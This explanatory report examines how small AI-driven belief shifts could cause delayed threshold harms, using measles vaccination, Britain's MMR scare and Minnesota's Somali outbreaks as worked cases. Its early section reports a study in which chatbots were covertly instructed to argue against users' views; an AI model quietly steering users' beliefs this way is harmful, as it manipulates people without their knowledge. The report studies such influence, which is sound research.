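# Detecting slow population-level harms from AI influence before thresholds are crossed

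## How small belief shifts become delayed harm

AI chatbots answer questions about health, money, politics and nearly everything else. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports more than one billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. At that scale, an influence on belief can be too weak to notice in any one person and still shift beliefs across a whole population. A belief shift is a change in the share of a population that holds a belief, or in how strongly people hold it on average. If one parent in a hundred started to doubt a vaccine, no family doctor would see a pattern, but among ten million parents there would be 100,000 new doubters.

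Some harms grow in step with the belief behind them, but a threshold harm stays near zero until some quantity passes a critical value, and then it grows quickly. With measles, for example, vaccine coverage (the share of children of a given age who have had the recommended doses) can fall for years while cases stay rare. Once too few people are immune, a single infected traveller can set off an epidemic, which may come years after people adopted the beliefs that lowered coverage.

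Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the term "accumulative AI risk" for harm that builds up through repeated use without any one clearly harmful event. They write mostly about a single user over many conversations, but they add that modest effects can become serious across large populations. They argue that such harm is hard to see, partly because there is no dramatic incident to investigate. People also bring prior beliefs to a chatbot, which makes it harder to tell what the chatbot caused, and researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a time span before measuring anything. Theirs is a position paper with no new data, and they note that the parallel with social media does not prove repeated AI use harmful.

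### From an AI answer to an outbreak

For vaccination, harm can begin when a parent asks a chatbot about the measles vaccine and the answer slightly changes what the parent believes. That small change is enough to alter whether the parent vaccinates, delays or refuses. If enough parents delay or refuse as a result, coverage falls. After several years of births at lower coverage, population immunity also falls, until enough people are susceptible for an imported case to start an outbreak.

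The effect of a belief shift can shrink or disappear at every step. In a hypothetical example, 40% of parents discuss vaccines with a chatbot, the share of those parents who doubt vaccines rises by 5 percentage points, and a quarter of the new doubters refuse the vaccine. Coverage then falls by 0.4 × 5 × 0.25, or half a percentage point. Most of these factors have not yet been measured.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave thousands of volunteers a chatbot for everyday use. They instructed some of the chatbots to argue quietly against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted. After eight weeks, four in ten of the users given these chatbots had never encountered the argument. Support for a specific payment had moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence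 interval −1.6 to 3.7), too little to distinguish from zero. Vaccines may differ, since worried parents raise the subject themselves and so give the chatbot an opening.

AI influence can also do good. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, more than ten times the effect of their own covert chatbot. A chatbot that answers a nervous parent's questions accurately and patiently could raise coverage, and the arithmetic below applies to increases as well.

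### Reproduction numbers and the herd immunity threshold

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The effective reproduction number, R, is the same average given existing immunity. An outbreak can grow when R is above 1. When R is below 1, each round of infection is on average smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out.

*Herd Immunity* (Fine, Eames and Heymann, 2011) illustrates the idea with an infection whose R0 is 4. In a population with no immunity, one case leads to 4, and those lead to 16. If three quarters of people are immune, three of every four contacts that would have spread the infection no longer do, and one case leads to one more. That level of immunity, 1 − 1/R0, is the herd immunity threshold, where R equals 1.

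Vaccines do not protect everyone who receives them. If c is coverage, e is the vaccine's effectiveness against infection and transmission, and nobody has immunity from past infection, then the immune share of the population is ec, and

R = R0(1 − ec).

Setting R to 1 and solving for c gives the critical coverage:

critical coverage = (1 − 1/R0) / e.

*Measles Elimination Status* (Michaud, 2026) gives an R0 of 12 to 18 for measles and an effectiveness of 97% for two vaccine doses. With R0 at the low end, 12, and coverage at 95%, R = 12 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.95) = 0.94. R is 0.83 at 96% coverage and 1.06 at 94%. A drop of one percentage point, from 95% to 94%, therefore raises R above 1, the threshold at which each case infects more than one other person on average.

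A one-point drop in vaccination coverage matters this much because the virus can spread only through people who are not immune. When coverage falls from 95% to 94%, a relative drop of about 1%, the non-immune share rises from 7.85% to 8.82%. That is an increase of about an eighth, and R rises by the same proportion.

Imported cases start to cause longer chains of infection before R reaches 1, which gives some warning that the threshold is near. Below the threshold, one imported case leads on average to 1 + R + R² + … cases, counting itself, which sums to 1/(1 − R). That is about 6 cases at 96% coverage and about 17 at 95%. At 94% the sum has no limit, and a chain that gets going can continue until too few susceptible people remain or health workers stop it. Chance makes any single chain a poor guide.

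### Why the harm arrives late

The worked example treats c as vaccination coverage across the whole population. Health agencies usually record coverage for one age group, such as children starting school, and one year of low coverage in that group barely changes a whole country's immunity. *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* (Winter and Moss, 2024) lists the rate at which unvaccinated children replenish the susceptible population among the main factors that determine whether measles persists.

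In a rough calculation, a population has 80 equal one-year age groups that mix evenly, all vaccinated at 96%, and coverage among new children drops abruptly to 90%. With R0 at 12, the national R rises above 1 only after about 20 years. The real delay would be shorter, because children spend much of their time with other children, and a school or district can pass its own threshold long before the country does.

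Herd immunity adds to the delay. People who miss the vaccine while measles is rare usually escape the infection too, and they grow up unprotected. Fine and colleagues attribute measles and mumps outbreaks among university students to this buildup of susceptible people.

Chance also affects when low immunity leads to an outbreak. In *Combining serological and contact data to derive target immunity levels*, Funk, Knapp and colleagues (2019) used blood-test surveys to estimate immunity in 17 European countries, adjusted for how much different age groups meet, and compared the results with measles cases over the following ten years. Latvia had the lowest adjusted immunity, 71%, but reported only 16 cases in the decade, while Spain had 95% and reported 3,419. Even so, the adjusted figures correctly predicted whether a country would have large outbreaks for about 70% of the countries. Low immunity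 raises the risk of an outbreak, but someone still has to bring the virus in. The delay can mislead a government into thinking that nothing is wrong, but it also gives time to vaccinate the children who missed out.

### A threshold known only roughly

The worked example used the bottom of the usual range for R0. With e held at 0.97, the rest of the range looks like this:

| Coverage | R if R0 = 12 | R if R0 = 15 | R if R0 = 18 |
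|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| 96% | 0.83 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| 94% | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.59 |
| **Critical coverage** | **94.5%** | **96.2%** | **97.4%** |

Critical coverage is therefore somewhere between about 94.5% and 97.4%. That range is nearly three percentage points wide, while the shift worth detecting may be one point or less.

The range of 12 to 18 for measles R0 is itself uncertain. Fu, Sbarra and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low- and middle-income settings*, trace it to a single study of early data from England and New York. They fitted one transmission model to 172 blood-test surveys from 57 countries. Only 22 of the resulting central estimates fell between 12 and 18, and three quarters were lower. The estimates ranged from 0.93 to 147, though the lowest cannot be taken at face value, because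 measles could not have kept circulating anywhere with an R0 below 1. Some of the spread comes from differences in who was surveyed. Surveys covering only children gave a typical R0 of about 13, while those that included adults gave about 5. These results make a precise national threshold hard to believe, although they don't directly change the American or British one.

Critical coverage also depends on how effective the vaccine is. Plans-Rubió (2020), in *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage*, repeats the calculation for a vaccine that is 95% effective, close to several field estimates. Critical coverage is then 96.5% for an R0 of 12 and 99.4% for an R0 of 18. Plans-Rubió concludes that the World Health Organization's 95% target is too low for Europe and should be 97%.

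The familiar 95% vaccination target is best read as a convention. According to Michaud, the usual reasoning is that herd immunity needs more than 95% of people to be immune, so campaigns aim for at least 95% coverage. But with a vaccine that is 97% effective, 95% coverage makes only about 92% of people immune. Reaching 95% immunity by vaccination alone would take about 98% coverage.

All of these calculations also assume that people mix at random and that the unvaccinated are spread evenly, which they seldom are. Winter and Moss describe a Dutch outbreak in 1999–2000 in which five cases at a small elementary school led to 2,961, even though reported national coverage was 96%. Fine and colleagues advise programme managers to be wary of target thresholds and to aim for 100% coverage, knowing that they will never reach it. It therefore makes little sense for anyone monitoring beliefs to wait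 until coverage falls to a particular number, since a steady fall from 97% deserves attention whether the true threshold is 96% or 94%.

### Detecting, attributing and acting

Detecting a change means showing that a belief, or coverage, has moved by more than chance would explain. This is hardest at the early stages of the chain. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the estimate for the basic-income payment was based on 2,566 people and had a standard error of 1.36 percentage points. By the usual rule of thumb, a trial that precise can reliably detect only changes of about 3.8 points or more. Reliably detecting a one-point change would take about 37,000 participants. Vaccination records cover enough children to reveal changes of a fraction of a point, but only after the parents have already decided.

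Attribution means establishing how much of the change a particular cause produced. This is difficult because of confounding, where two things move together because a third affects both, and reverse causation, since a parent may turn to a chatbot because they already doubt vaccines. Coverage can also fall because vaccination worked. Fine and colleagues explain that when a disease is rare, people worry more about the vaccine's small burdens and feared side effects than about the infection, so the incentive to vaccinate weakens without anyone having been misled. In explaining how the United States lost its measles elimination status in 2026, Michaud lists public-health funding cuts, mixed messages from officials, vaccine scepticism and falling trust as causes, but not AI.

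Officials can often respond to a possible harm before they know its cause. If vaccination coverage slips in one district, the health department can send reminders and open catch-up clinics without knowing why, and a false alarm wastes some postage and staff time. Knowing the cause matters more when asking an AI developer to change how its chatbot discusses vaccines. The developer should correct plainly wrong answers anyway, but a claim that the chatbot is driving down coverage needs evidence that separates its influence from everything else parents read and hear.

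### What vaccination can stand in for

Beliefs about vaccination are unusually well suited to studying this problem because few other beliefs can be traced so completely from what people think to what happens to them. A short formula gives the threshold, though its inputs are rough. Many countries have decades of coverage records, blood tests can measure immunity directly, and doctors report cases.

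That is also the main reason to be cautious about generalising from it. Nobody can calculate how much distrust of courts or banks a society can absorb, and there is no strong reason to think a sharp threshold exists. Elections have an exact threshold, and Velez and colleagues note that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close race, but because ballots are secret, there is no record of who changed their vote. For most beliefs, survey answers are the last measurement available before the harm occurs.

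Where schools require the vaccine, coverage can hold steady while belief in it declines, so stable coverage is less reassuring than it looks. A missed dose is also easy to make up at a later appointment, whereas most other things people do on a mistaken belief are harder to correct. Vaccination records can also be inaccurate or incomplete. Fine and colleagues mention late and sometimes falsified statistics, private clinics that report nothing, and mass campaigns that count doses without recording who received them.

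## Britain's MMR scare and the epidemics that followed, 1998 to 2013

Over about fifteen years, Britain's scare over the MMR vaccine, a single injection against measles, mumps and rubella, went from a shift in beliefs to an epidemic, and British institutions kept records at almost every step.

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about twelve children with developmental disorders and bowel symptoms. The parents of eight of them blamed the MMR vaccine. The paper stated that "we did not prove an association", according to *MMR vaccine and autism*, a 2010 *BMJ* article published after *The Lancet* had retracted the paper. But at the press conference Wakefield suggested giving the three vaccines separately until further research had cleared the combined one. In *Anatomy of a Health Scare* (2008), Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth count three more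 rounds of claims, in April 2000, spring 2001 and spring 2002. By 2003 a large body of research had looked for a link and found none.

The press was slow to take up the story. Anderberg and colleagues found only 15 articles about it on the BBC's news website in 1998 and 1999 together, then 20 in a single quarter in spring 2001. Another burst of coverage followed in early 2002, after a BBC television documentary raised doubts about the vaccine and reporters pressed the prime minister, Tony Blair, to reveal whether his baby son had received it. Speers and Lewis, in *Journalists and jabs*, collected 521 news stories that mentioned MMR between 28 January and 15 September 2002, 57% of which appeared in the first month.

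MMR uptake among two-year-olds in England peaked at 92% in 1995. It slipped by 2 to 3 percentage points in the figures for 1998 to 2000 and then dropped steeply, falling about 11 points in total between 1997 and 2003. The low point was just under 80%, which *Largest group of children affected by measles outbreak in Wales* (Wise, 2013) dates to 2002–03 and *Measles* (Ramsay, 2013) dates to 2003–04. None of the 95 English health areas that Anderberg and colleagues studied had uptake below 75% in 1997, but fifteen did in 2003. Ramsay gives 82.4% for Wales at the low point, and about 88% for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

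Uptake then recovered, rising by about 4 percentage points in the first two years. *Measles resurgence in England* (Hani, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of English five-year-olds with at least one dose reached 95% for the first time in 2016–17, which was after the epidemic.

### Swansea, ten years after the low point

The outbreak around Swansea, in south Wales, became known in November 2012. By 18 April 2013, there were 808 cases, and 77 people had been in hospital. Children and teenagers aged 10 to 18 were the largest group. Vaccination teams went into local schools, and health boards opened drop-in clinics. Public Health Wales declared the outbreak over in July, with 1,219 registered cases, according to Fit for Travel's *Measles in the United Kingdom (Update)* (2013).

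The ages closely match the timing of the scare. British children were due their first MMR dose at about 13 months, so those aged 10 to 18 in April 2013 were due it between about May 1995 and May 2004. The oldest were due their first dose before Wakefield's paper, but they were due their second, at around four, in the years when parents were losing confidence in the vaccine.

Measles was so rare in those years that few unvaccinated children became immune by catching it. *The potential for measles transmission in England* (Choi, Gay and colleagues, 2008) assumed that English children born since 1990 had almost no natural immunity.

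These children also became more likely to infect one another as they grew up, even though their immunity had not changed. Choi and colleagues built their model from estimates of how many people of each age one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. An infected pre-school child would infect about 2 others in the same age group, while an infected secondary-school pupil would infect more than 7. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore sets stricter limits for older children. The age bands in the table differ slightly between columns.

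| Age group | Infections caused within the group by one case, if nobody is immune | WHO limit on the share susceptible | Estimated share susceptible, England, 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-school | 1.9 | 15% | 27% |
| Primary school | 5.0 | 10% | 13% |
| Secondary school | 7.5 | 5% | 9% |

A year group in which 12% of children are susceptible would be within the WHO limit for age four but at more than twice the limit for age twelve. The doctors Wise quotes in April 2013 expected more outbreaks for this reason, as the children who had missed their doses moved into secondary schools.

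### What COVER and the surveys showed

The fall in MMR uptake was visible before the Swansea epidemic because a national programme called COVER (Cover of Vaccination Evaluated Rapidly) had collected quarterly coverage figures for every health district in England since before the scare. It counts the children who turn two that quarter and the share of them who have had each vaccine, and it does the same for children who turn five.

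The areas that Anderberg and colleagues studied had some 580,000 births a year, so chance hardly affects the national figure, and a change of about 0.3 percentage points from one quarter to the next would stand out. The figure lags parents' decisions by nearly a year, because parents decide when the child is 13 months old and vaccination is counted at the second birthday.

The health authorities also commissioned regular surveys of mothers, which don't have that delay. About 2,000 mothers a year rated the safety of each vaccine on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "high risk". Anderberg and colleagues plot the share who chose one of the two safest ratings against MMR uptake, and the two lines fall and recover together. Ramsay reports that worry peaked around 2001, when 24% of parents thought the vaccine was a greater risk than the diseases. But if 70% of mothers call a vaccine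 safe, a sample of 2,000 can reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more from one year to the next. That was precise enough to detect the MMR scare, but it would miss the one-point shifts that matter close to the herd immunity threshold.

COVER's weakness was its record-keeping. Auditors checked 836 London children whom the system listed as unvaccinated at age five and found that 24% had received at least one dose. When a family moves, the old district may keep counting the child. The figures also omit single measles vaccines that parents bought privately. These errors all make coverage look lower than it was. They matter little for detecting an 11-point fall, but a great deal for judging whether R in a particular district is 0.9 or 1.1.

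### Estimating R from the size of outbreaks

Jansen, Stollenwerk and colleagues found a way to approach the threshold question without using vaccination records. Their paper, *Measles Outbreaks in a Population with Declining Vaccine Uptake*, appeared in *Science* in August 2003, when uptake was near its lowest and nine years before the Swansea epidemic.

Below the threshold, the average chain of infection has 1/(1 − R) cases, so investigators who trace many chains and find a mean size of M can estimate R as 1 − 1/M. They don't need to know how contagious the virus is or how many people are immune, because the chain sizes already reflect both.

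Jansen and colleagues had data on outbreaks in England and Wales from 1995 to 2002, sorted by who had been in contact with whom. They left out isolated cases, which the data tended to misrepresent. Without the smallest chains the average is larger, so they used a different rule, R ≈ 1 − 2/m, where m is the mean size of outbreaks with at least two cases. A simple model leads to the same rule. If the number of people each case infects follows a geometric distribution, an imported case infects nobody with probability 1/(1 + R). Subtracting those single-case chains from the overall mean, and dividing by the share of chains that remain, gives

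m = [1/(1 − R) − 1/(1 + R)] ÷ [R/(1 + R)] = 2/(1 − R).

The estimate of R for 1995 to 1998 was 0.47 (90% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.55), which corresponds to a mean outbreak of about 4 cases. For 1999 to 2002 it was 0.82 (0.71 to 0.87), or about 11 cases. The intervals do not overlap, and chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. The distribution of outbreak sizes also changed after 1998 and came close to the pattern expected when R is exactly 1. In theory, the probability of an outbreak of at least x cases then falls in proportion to 1/√x, so outbreaks of 400 or more should be half as common as outbreaks of 100 or more.

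The method gave a real early warning at little cost, but it has limits. Near the threshold, a few very large outbreaks dominate the mean, so a large outbreak at one school can change the estimate a lot. Missed cases make outbreaks look smaller, and a missed link can split one outbreak into two. Both errors lower the estimate of R. A national average is also a poor guide to R in London. Finally, the formula can't show that the threshold has been crossed, because 1 − 2/m is below 1 for any finite m.

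R also rose surprisingly fast. It is roughly proportional to the share of people who are not immune, so a rise from 0.47 to 0.82 means that this share grew by about three quarters. Yet MMR uptake had fallen by only a few percentage points over most of those years, and only among the youngest children. Jansen and colleagues allow that earlier changes to the vaccination programme may have contributed. A likely candidate is the campaign of November 1994, which offered a measles and rubella vaccine to all schoolchildren aged 5 to 16 and reached 92% of them. It would have left unusually few children susceptible in 1995, and R would have climbed from that low base as younger cohorts grew up, even without a scare. The outbreak sizes were therefore evidence of a growing danger but not of its cause.

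### Why the warning did not prevent the epidemic

The most closely watched figure, MMR uptake at age two, was a poor guide to the risk of an epidemic because it covered only the newest year group, while the risk depended on everyone who had missed the vaccine so far. From 2004 uptake among two-year-olds was improving and the scare seemed to be ending. Choi and colleagues estimated that 1.1 to 1.3 million English children aged 2 to 17 were susceptible in 2004–05, and projected that the number would keep rising if coverage held steady. A parent who regained confidence in 2005 would vaccinate a new baby, but a seven-year-old who had missed the vaccine in 1999 would stay unprotected unless someone sought out that child.

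Health authorities tried to vaccinate children who had missed MMR, but they reached too few of them. After early estimates of the risk in London, the city's primary care trusts (then the local health bodies) ran a catch-up campaign in primary schools. The campaign had to reach 40% of unvaccinated pupils to remove the risk of a major outbreak. It vaccinated more than 40,000 children, just over 17,000 of whom had never had a dose, and the first evaluation found only a modest reduction in risk. Vaccination is voluntary in Britain, so the trusts could only offer it. England's chief medical officer then announced a national catch-up programme, which ran in 2008–09, but a measles epidemic still followed in Swansea.

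The forecasts were also hard to act on. Choi and colleagues calculated that R exceeded 1 in 14 of 99 English districts, 11 of them in London, and that an outbreak of up to 100,000 cases was possible. But they were surprised that no major epidemic had already occurred, and took this as a sign that the London records were missing vaccinations. When they assumed that half of the children listed as unvaccinated had received a dose, and that half of those listed with one dose had received two, the possible outbreak fell to about 6,000 cases. A health official in 2008 could reasonably have read the paper as a warning of a major epidemic in London or as a reason to correct the vaccination records. The big outbreak later occurred in Wales, which the model did not cover.

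A campaign aimed at the right ages did work. In 2013 England offered MMR to 10–16-year-olds who had missed it, and Hani and colleagues credit targeted campaigns, especially this one, with helping to halt transmission. Choi and colleagues had recommended much the same five years earlier, with priority for children born between 1997 and 2003.

### How far Wakefield was the cause

The dates only partly support the usual account that Wakefield's paper caused the fall in MMR uptake. Uptake had already slipped by about a percentage point between 1995 and 1998. After the paper came out, uptake fell slowly for three years, and the steep fall came at roughly the same time as the heavy press coverage.

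COVER's delay makes even that comparison less clear. The children in the 2001 figures, the first to show the steep fall, were due their vaccine between May 2000 and April 2001, mostly before the surge of articles. Some of their parents may have postponed the appointment and then decided against it when the articles appeared, but the annual figures can't show how many.

*Impact of adverse publicity on MMR vaccine uptake*, by Friederichs, Cameron and Robertson, used individual records for more than a million Scottish children. The sharpest drop in uptake started with children born from 1999 onwards, according to Infection Control Today's *Vulnerability to Measles Infection Among Nursery School Children Has Risen Sharply*. If the 1998 paper had reduced uptake immediately, that drop should have started with children born in 1997. The researchers concluded that bad publicity had a gradual, cumulative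 effect.

Comparing health areas over time, Anderberg and colleagues estimated that MMR uptake fell by about ten percentage points more among parents who had stayed in education past 18 than among other parents. Most of that gap opened early, when there was little in the news, so a few articles may have been enough to deter parents who followed health research closely. The more educated parents also became less likely to accept other childhood vaccines that nobody had criticised. A general change in parents' circumstances is a less convincing explanation, because the shift was concentrated in the group quickest to pick up new medical claims. The estimates rest on area averages, and every area contained both more and less educated parents.

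Speers and Lewis looked at what the public took from the coverage. Two thirds of the people they interviewed in 2002 could name autism as the condition linked to MMR in the news, although only a quarter of the stories mentioned Wakefield. Asked which they would choose, 30% said three separate vaccines, an option with no evidence behind it. Both surveys took place after the February peak, so there is no earlier measurement to compare them with. More tellingly, Speers and Lewis note that critics also attacked the vaccine in the United States, Sweden and Germany without seriously reducing national vaccination rates. The 1998 paper was available in those countries too, but they did not have Britain's intense coverage.

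It is fair to blame the scare as a whole for most of the fall in uptake. Dividing the blame between Wakefield and the newspapers is probably impossible, because new papers by Wakefield set off the bursts of coverage in both 2001 and 2002. The news also reached every group of British parents, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and even excellent records of uptake could not show how much each contributed.

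### Elimination gained and lost

The WHO counts measles as eliminated from a country once the virus has stopped circulating there continuously, even if imported cases still cause small outbreaks. According to Hani and colleagues, the United Kingdom achieved elimination in 2016, lost it in 2018 after repeated importations from the rest of Europe, and regained it in 2021, when pandemic restrictions had stopped the virus from spreading. It lost that status again in January 2026, based on figures for 2024. England had 2,911 confirmed cases in 2024, the most since 2012, according to ADPH's *UK loses its measles elimination status* (2026).

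This resurgence mostly involved a new generation. Of the 2,821 people with confirmed measles between October 2023 and September 2024, 59% were under 10, and in 2023–24 only 88.9% of two-year-olds had received a first dose. Hani and colleagues point to difficulty getting appointments, disruption from the pandemic and vaccine hesitancy. The older gap had not closed either, as about a tenth of the patients were in their twenties, roughly the same people who were teenagers during the Swansea epidemic.

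The UK Health Security Agency had again warned of an outbreak in advance. Its 2023 risk assessment predicted a large one in London. Nearly half of the cases occurred there, but there were far fewer than the agency expected, and Hani and colleagues suspect that vaccination records were again missing doses that people had received.

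## Minnesota's Somali community: a fall that the state average hid

Britain's MMR scare reached the whole country, and the fall in vaccination showed in the national figure. In Minnesota, vaccination fell much more steeply in one community, the Somali Americans who live mostly in and around Minneapolis, but the group was too small to move the state's figure much.

In *Measles in Minnesota*, Ehresmann (2019), who directed infectious-disease control at the Minnesota Department of Health, compared MMR vaccination among Minnesota-born children of Somali descent and other children born in the state. Of the Somali children born in 2004, 92% had a first dose by their second birthday, compared with 88% of the other children. For children born in 2014, the Somali rate fell to 42%, while the rate for other children was almost unchanged at 89%.

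Other published figures agree once they are matched by place and year. Hall, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) give 35.6% for 2014 in *Measles Outbreak*, a report for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but that figure covers only Hennepin County, which contains Minneapolis. A *BMJ* news article, *Measles outbreak in Somali American community follows anti-vaccine talks*, gives rates of 92% for 2004 and 42% for 2014. Those are birth years, so the 42% describes children who turned two in 2016.

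Coverage among Minnesota kindergartners looked safe at 95.7% in the 2011–12 school year, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota officials urge parents to vaccinate children amid falling immunization rates*. By then only 54% of Somali two-year-olds in Hennepin County had received a dose. The kindergarten figure combined Somali children with everyone else, and it lagged because most children starting kindergarten in 2011 were born before the decline began.

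### The outbreak of 2017

On 10 April 2017 the health department learned of an unvaccinated two-year-old who was in hospital with a fever and rash and had no history of travel. Within days it had confirmed measles in three children from the same child care centre. Investigators never found out who had brought the virus in, which Hall and colleagues take as a sign that earlier cases had gone unreported.

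Ehresmann's final count is 75 cases, 61 of them in people of Somali descent and 68 in unvaccinated people. The median age was two, and 21 patients went to hospital. The county figures in the department's announcement, *Health officials declare end of measles outbreak*, add up to 79, and some later accounts repeat that total.

More than 8,000 people may have been exposed. Health workers checked the vaccination records of those exposed at schools and child care centres, and told more than 500 susceptible people to stay away for 21 days. Ehresmann describes one child care centre that handed over its attendance list immediately, and the virus spread little further. Another took about two weeks, and by then the infection had reached households, schools and the wider community. The known costs, excluding parents' lost wages, came to $2.3 million, or about $31,000 a case.

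### How the belief spread

According to Ehresmann, Somali parents in 2000 valued immunisation. Kamal Hassan, who had measles as a child, said in WGBH's *In Minnesota, a measles outbreak exposes the gaps in public health* (2017) that people in Somalia did not question vaccines and that the doubts began in the United States.

In 2008 a local television station reported Somali parents' concern about how many of their children were in special education, and one parent blamed vaccines. Anti-vaccine groups then approached the community, and Andrew Wakefield met with parents several times. The *BMJ* article dates at least two of those meetings to 2010–11, when uptake was already falling quickly. Hall and colleagues trace the decline to children born from 2008 onwards, whose first dose was due from 2009. Those meetings therefore came too late to start the fall, though they may well have prolonged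 it.

Parents also judged the MMR vaccine by the families around them. A review, *Why Parents Say No to Having Their Children Vaccinated against Measles*, quotes one who had refused it: "my evidence is the Somali children I see who have autism". Another accepted every vaccine except "the triple-letter vaccine".

The worry about autism was reasonable, even though blaming the MMR vaccine was wrong. HuffPost reported that a University of Minnesota study found autism in 1 in 32 Somali children and 1 in 36 white children, compared with 1 in 48 children overall. Newer estimates for four-year-olds put the Somali rate at 3.5 times the white rate, according to Daily Pioneer's *Fear among Somali community compounds public health woe*, and researchers don't know why. Officials could confidently rule out the vaccine but couldn't offer another cause.

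Being Somali does not itself make parents refuse MMR. Hussein (2022), in *Enablers and barriers associated with high MMR uptake among the Finnish Somali population*, reports that MMR coverage in Finland is in part higher among Somali children than among ethnic Finns. Early results from interviews with mothers there pointed to trust in the health system as the main reason. Minnesota differed in the information circulating in the community and in whom parents trusted.

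### Why an early warning did not reverse the fall

Minnesota's health department had measured the fall in Somali vaccination coverage, and knew the reason for it, years before the larger outbreak in 2017. Its outreach to the community dates from 2008, according to *Containing a measles outbreak in Minnesota, 2017*, and in 2010 the state began systematically monitoring childhood coverage through its vaccination registry. In 2011 a toddler who had caught measles in Kenya set off an outbreak of 21 cases. *An Outbreak of Measles in an Undervaccinated Community* (2014) describes the drop in Somali coverage and reports that seven of the nine unvaccinated patients old enough for MMR had gone without it amid safety concerns.

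The health department's early message did not match the community's worry about autism. Ehresmann told HuffPost that the department had at first concentrated on the vaccine's safety. By 2019 Ehresmann believed that nobody could address immunisation without addressing autism, and that the message had to come from respected people within the community. Supply alone achieved little at a clinic that a Minneapolis children's hospital held during the 2011 outbreak. The hospital prepared 600 doses and 24 people came, three of them Somali, according to the Associated Press's *Autism fears, measles spike among Minn. Somalis* (2011).

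The department hired Somali staff and worked with imams, but anti-vaccine groups were active too. WGBH's *Unfounded autism fears are fueling Minnesota's measles outbreak* (2017) describes a meeting these groups held in Minneapolis during the 2017 outbreak, where some of the audience shouted down doctors.

The measles outbreak did more to persuade parents to vaccinate. Weekly MMR doses across the state rose from 2,700 before the outbreak to 9,964 by the second week of May. The department later phoned 300 Somali families who had delayed MMR and then accepted it, and most said they accepted it because they feared measles. That motive weakens once an outbreak ends. Personal relationships build more lasting trust, but Ehresmann described them in slides as "not scalable".

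Coverage kept falling. McDill (2025) reports in *New study finds significant disparities by ethnicity and race in measles vaccination rates* that a University of Minnesota analysis of children born from 2017 to 2021 found that about a third of Somali children had received a dose of measles vaccine by age two. The Daily Pioneer article puts the latest figure at about 24%, after four outbreaks since 2011. Sahan Journal reports that one of those outbreaks, in 2022, infected 22 children, 14 of whom had caught measles abroad. Another had reached 30 cases by late August 2024. Mobile clinics had started to make some progress when a federal immigration crackdown in the winter of 2025–26 kept families indoors and paused the work.

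Some of these parents are probably delaying the vaccine rather than refusing it for good. *Measles Vaccination Coverage After a Postelimination Outbreak* (Martoma, Martoma and Majumder, 2025) covers a large network of children's clinics in Ohio after a measles outbreak there. At the start of that outbreak, 35.7% of Somali children had received their first dose on time, by 16 months, compared with 55.4% of other children. But among children aged seven and over, 77.0% of Somali children and 77.3% of others had received at least one dose by their seventh birthday. If Minnesota is similar, the figure at age two exaggerates the lasting gap. It still describes the children most at risk in 2017, when half the patients were about two or younger.

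### How clustering defeats a safe average

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of a state's children belong to one close-knit group. Vaccination coverage in the group drops from 92% to 42% and stays at 96% among everyone else. The state average falls by 0.02 × 50, or one percentage point, from 95.9% to 94.9%. With an R0 of 12 and a vaccine that is 97% effective, the formula for an evenly mixed population gives an R of 0.95, just below the threshold of 1.

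But if the group's members meet only one another, R among them is

12 × (1 − 0.97 × 0.42) = 7.1.

Real communities fall between complete separation and even mixing. The table treats the state as two groups in which everyone has the same number of contacts. R is the average number of people each case infects once an outbreak has settled into a steady pattern across both groups.

| Share of the group's contacts that are with each other | R |
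|---|---|
| 2% (even mixing) | 0.95 |
| 10% | 1.08 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 6.4 |
| 100% | 7.1 |

R passes 1 once about 6% of the group's contacts are with other members. Any community with its own child care centres, places of worship and large families is likely to be well above that.

Immune people stop an outbreak only when they come between infected and susceptible people. A vaccinated child at the other end of the state doesn't protect a room of unvaccinated toddlers in Minneapolis, yet the state average counts every child equally. Outside the group, R is still below 1, so infections that escape from it soon die out. The 2017 outbreak followed a similar pattern, with four fifths of its cases in one community.

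An R of 7 is too high for the real community as a whole, because the 42% vaccination rate applied only to one year's toddlers. Many older siblings had been vaccinated, and some adults had had measles. An R of 7 is more plausible among two-year-olds in child care.

Minnesota also had clusters of low vaccination outside the Somali community. In *It Could Have Been Much Worse*, Leslie, Delamater and Yang (2018) found that MMR coverage among children entering kindergarten in the state from 2012 to 2016 ranged from 58.3% to 100% between school districts.

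### Choosing which groups to watch

Minnesota could see the fall because it could break its registry down by descent. For example, Leeds and Muscoplat (2017), in *Timeliness of Receipt of Early Childhood Vaccinations Among Children of Immigrants*, combined the registry with state birth records and compared coverage by the mother's region of origin. The breakdown had a practical use in 2017, when, eight days after the first report, the department recommended an early second dose for Somali children throughout the state.

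An agency that waits for an outbreak before choosing which groups to measure will have no baseline. Because the first measles dose is due at 12 to 15 months, an agency could also detect a fall eight months sooner by measuring coverage at 16 months instead of at the second birthday. In Ohio, clinic records had shown coverage at 16 months dropping from 72% to 62% by mid-2020, two years before the outbreak there, according to *Epidemiologic Analysis of a Postelimination Measles Outbreak in Central Ohio, 2022–2023*.

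Small numbers limit what such monitoring can detect. In a group with 1,000 births a year and 90% coverage, coverage has to change by nearly 4 points from one year to the next before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That would have been more than sensitive enough to detect the fall in Minnesota. Surveys of belief are much less sensitive to changes in small groups. The British survey of 2,000 mothers could detect changes of about 4 points in the whole sample, but in a group of 40 mothers, 2% of that sample, the smallest detectable change would be nearly 30 points. An agency that wants to follow beliefs in a small community has to survey it separately. Monitoring many groups also produces false alarms. With 50 groups and a 5% error rate for each, two or three will seem to change every year by chance.

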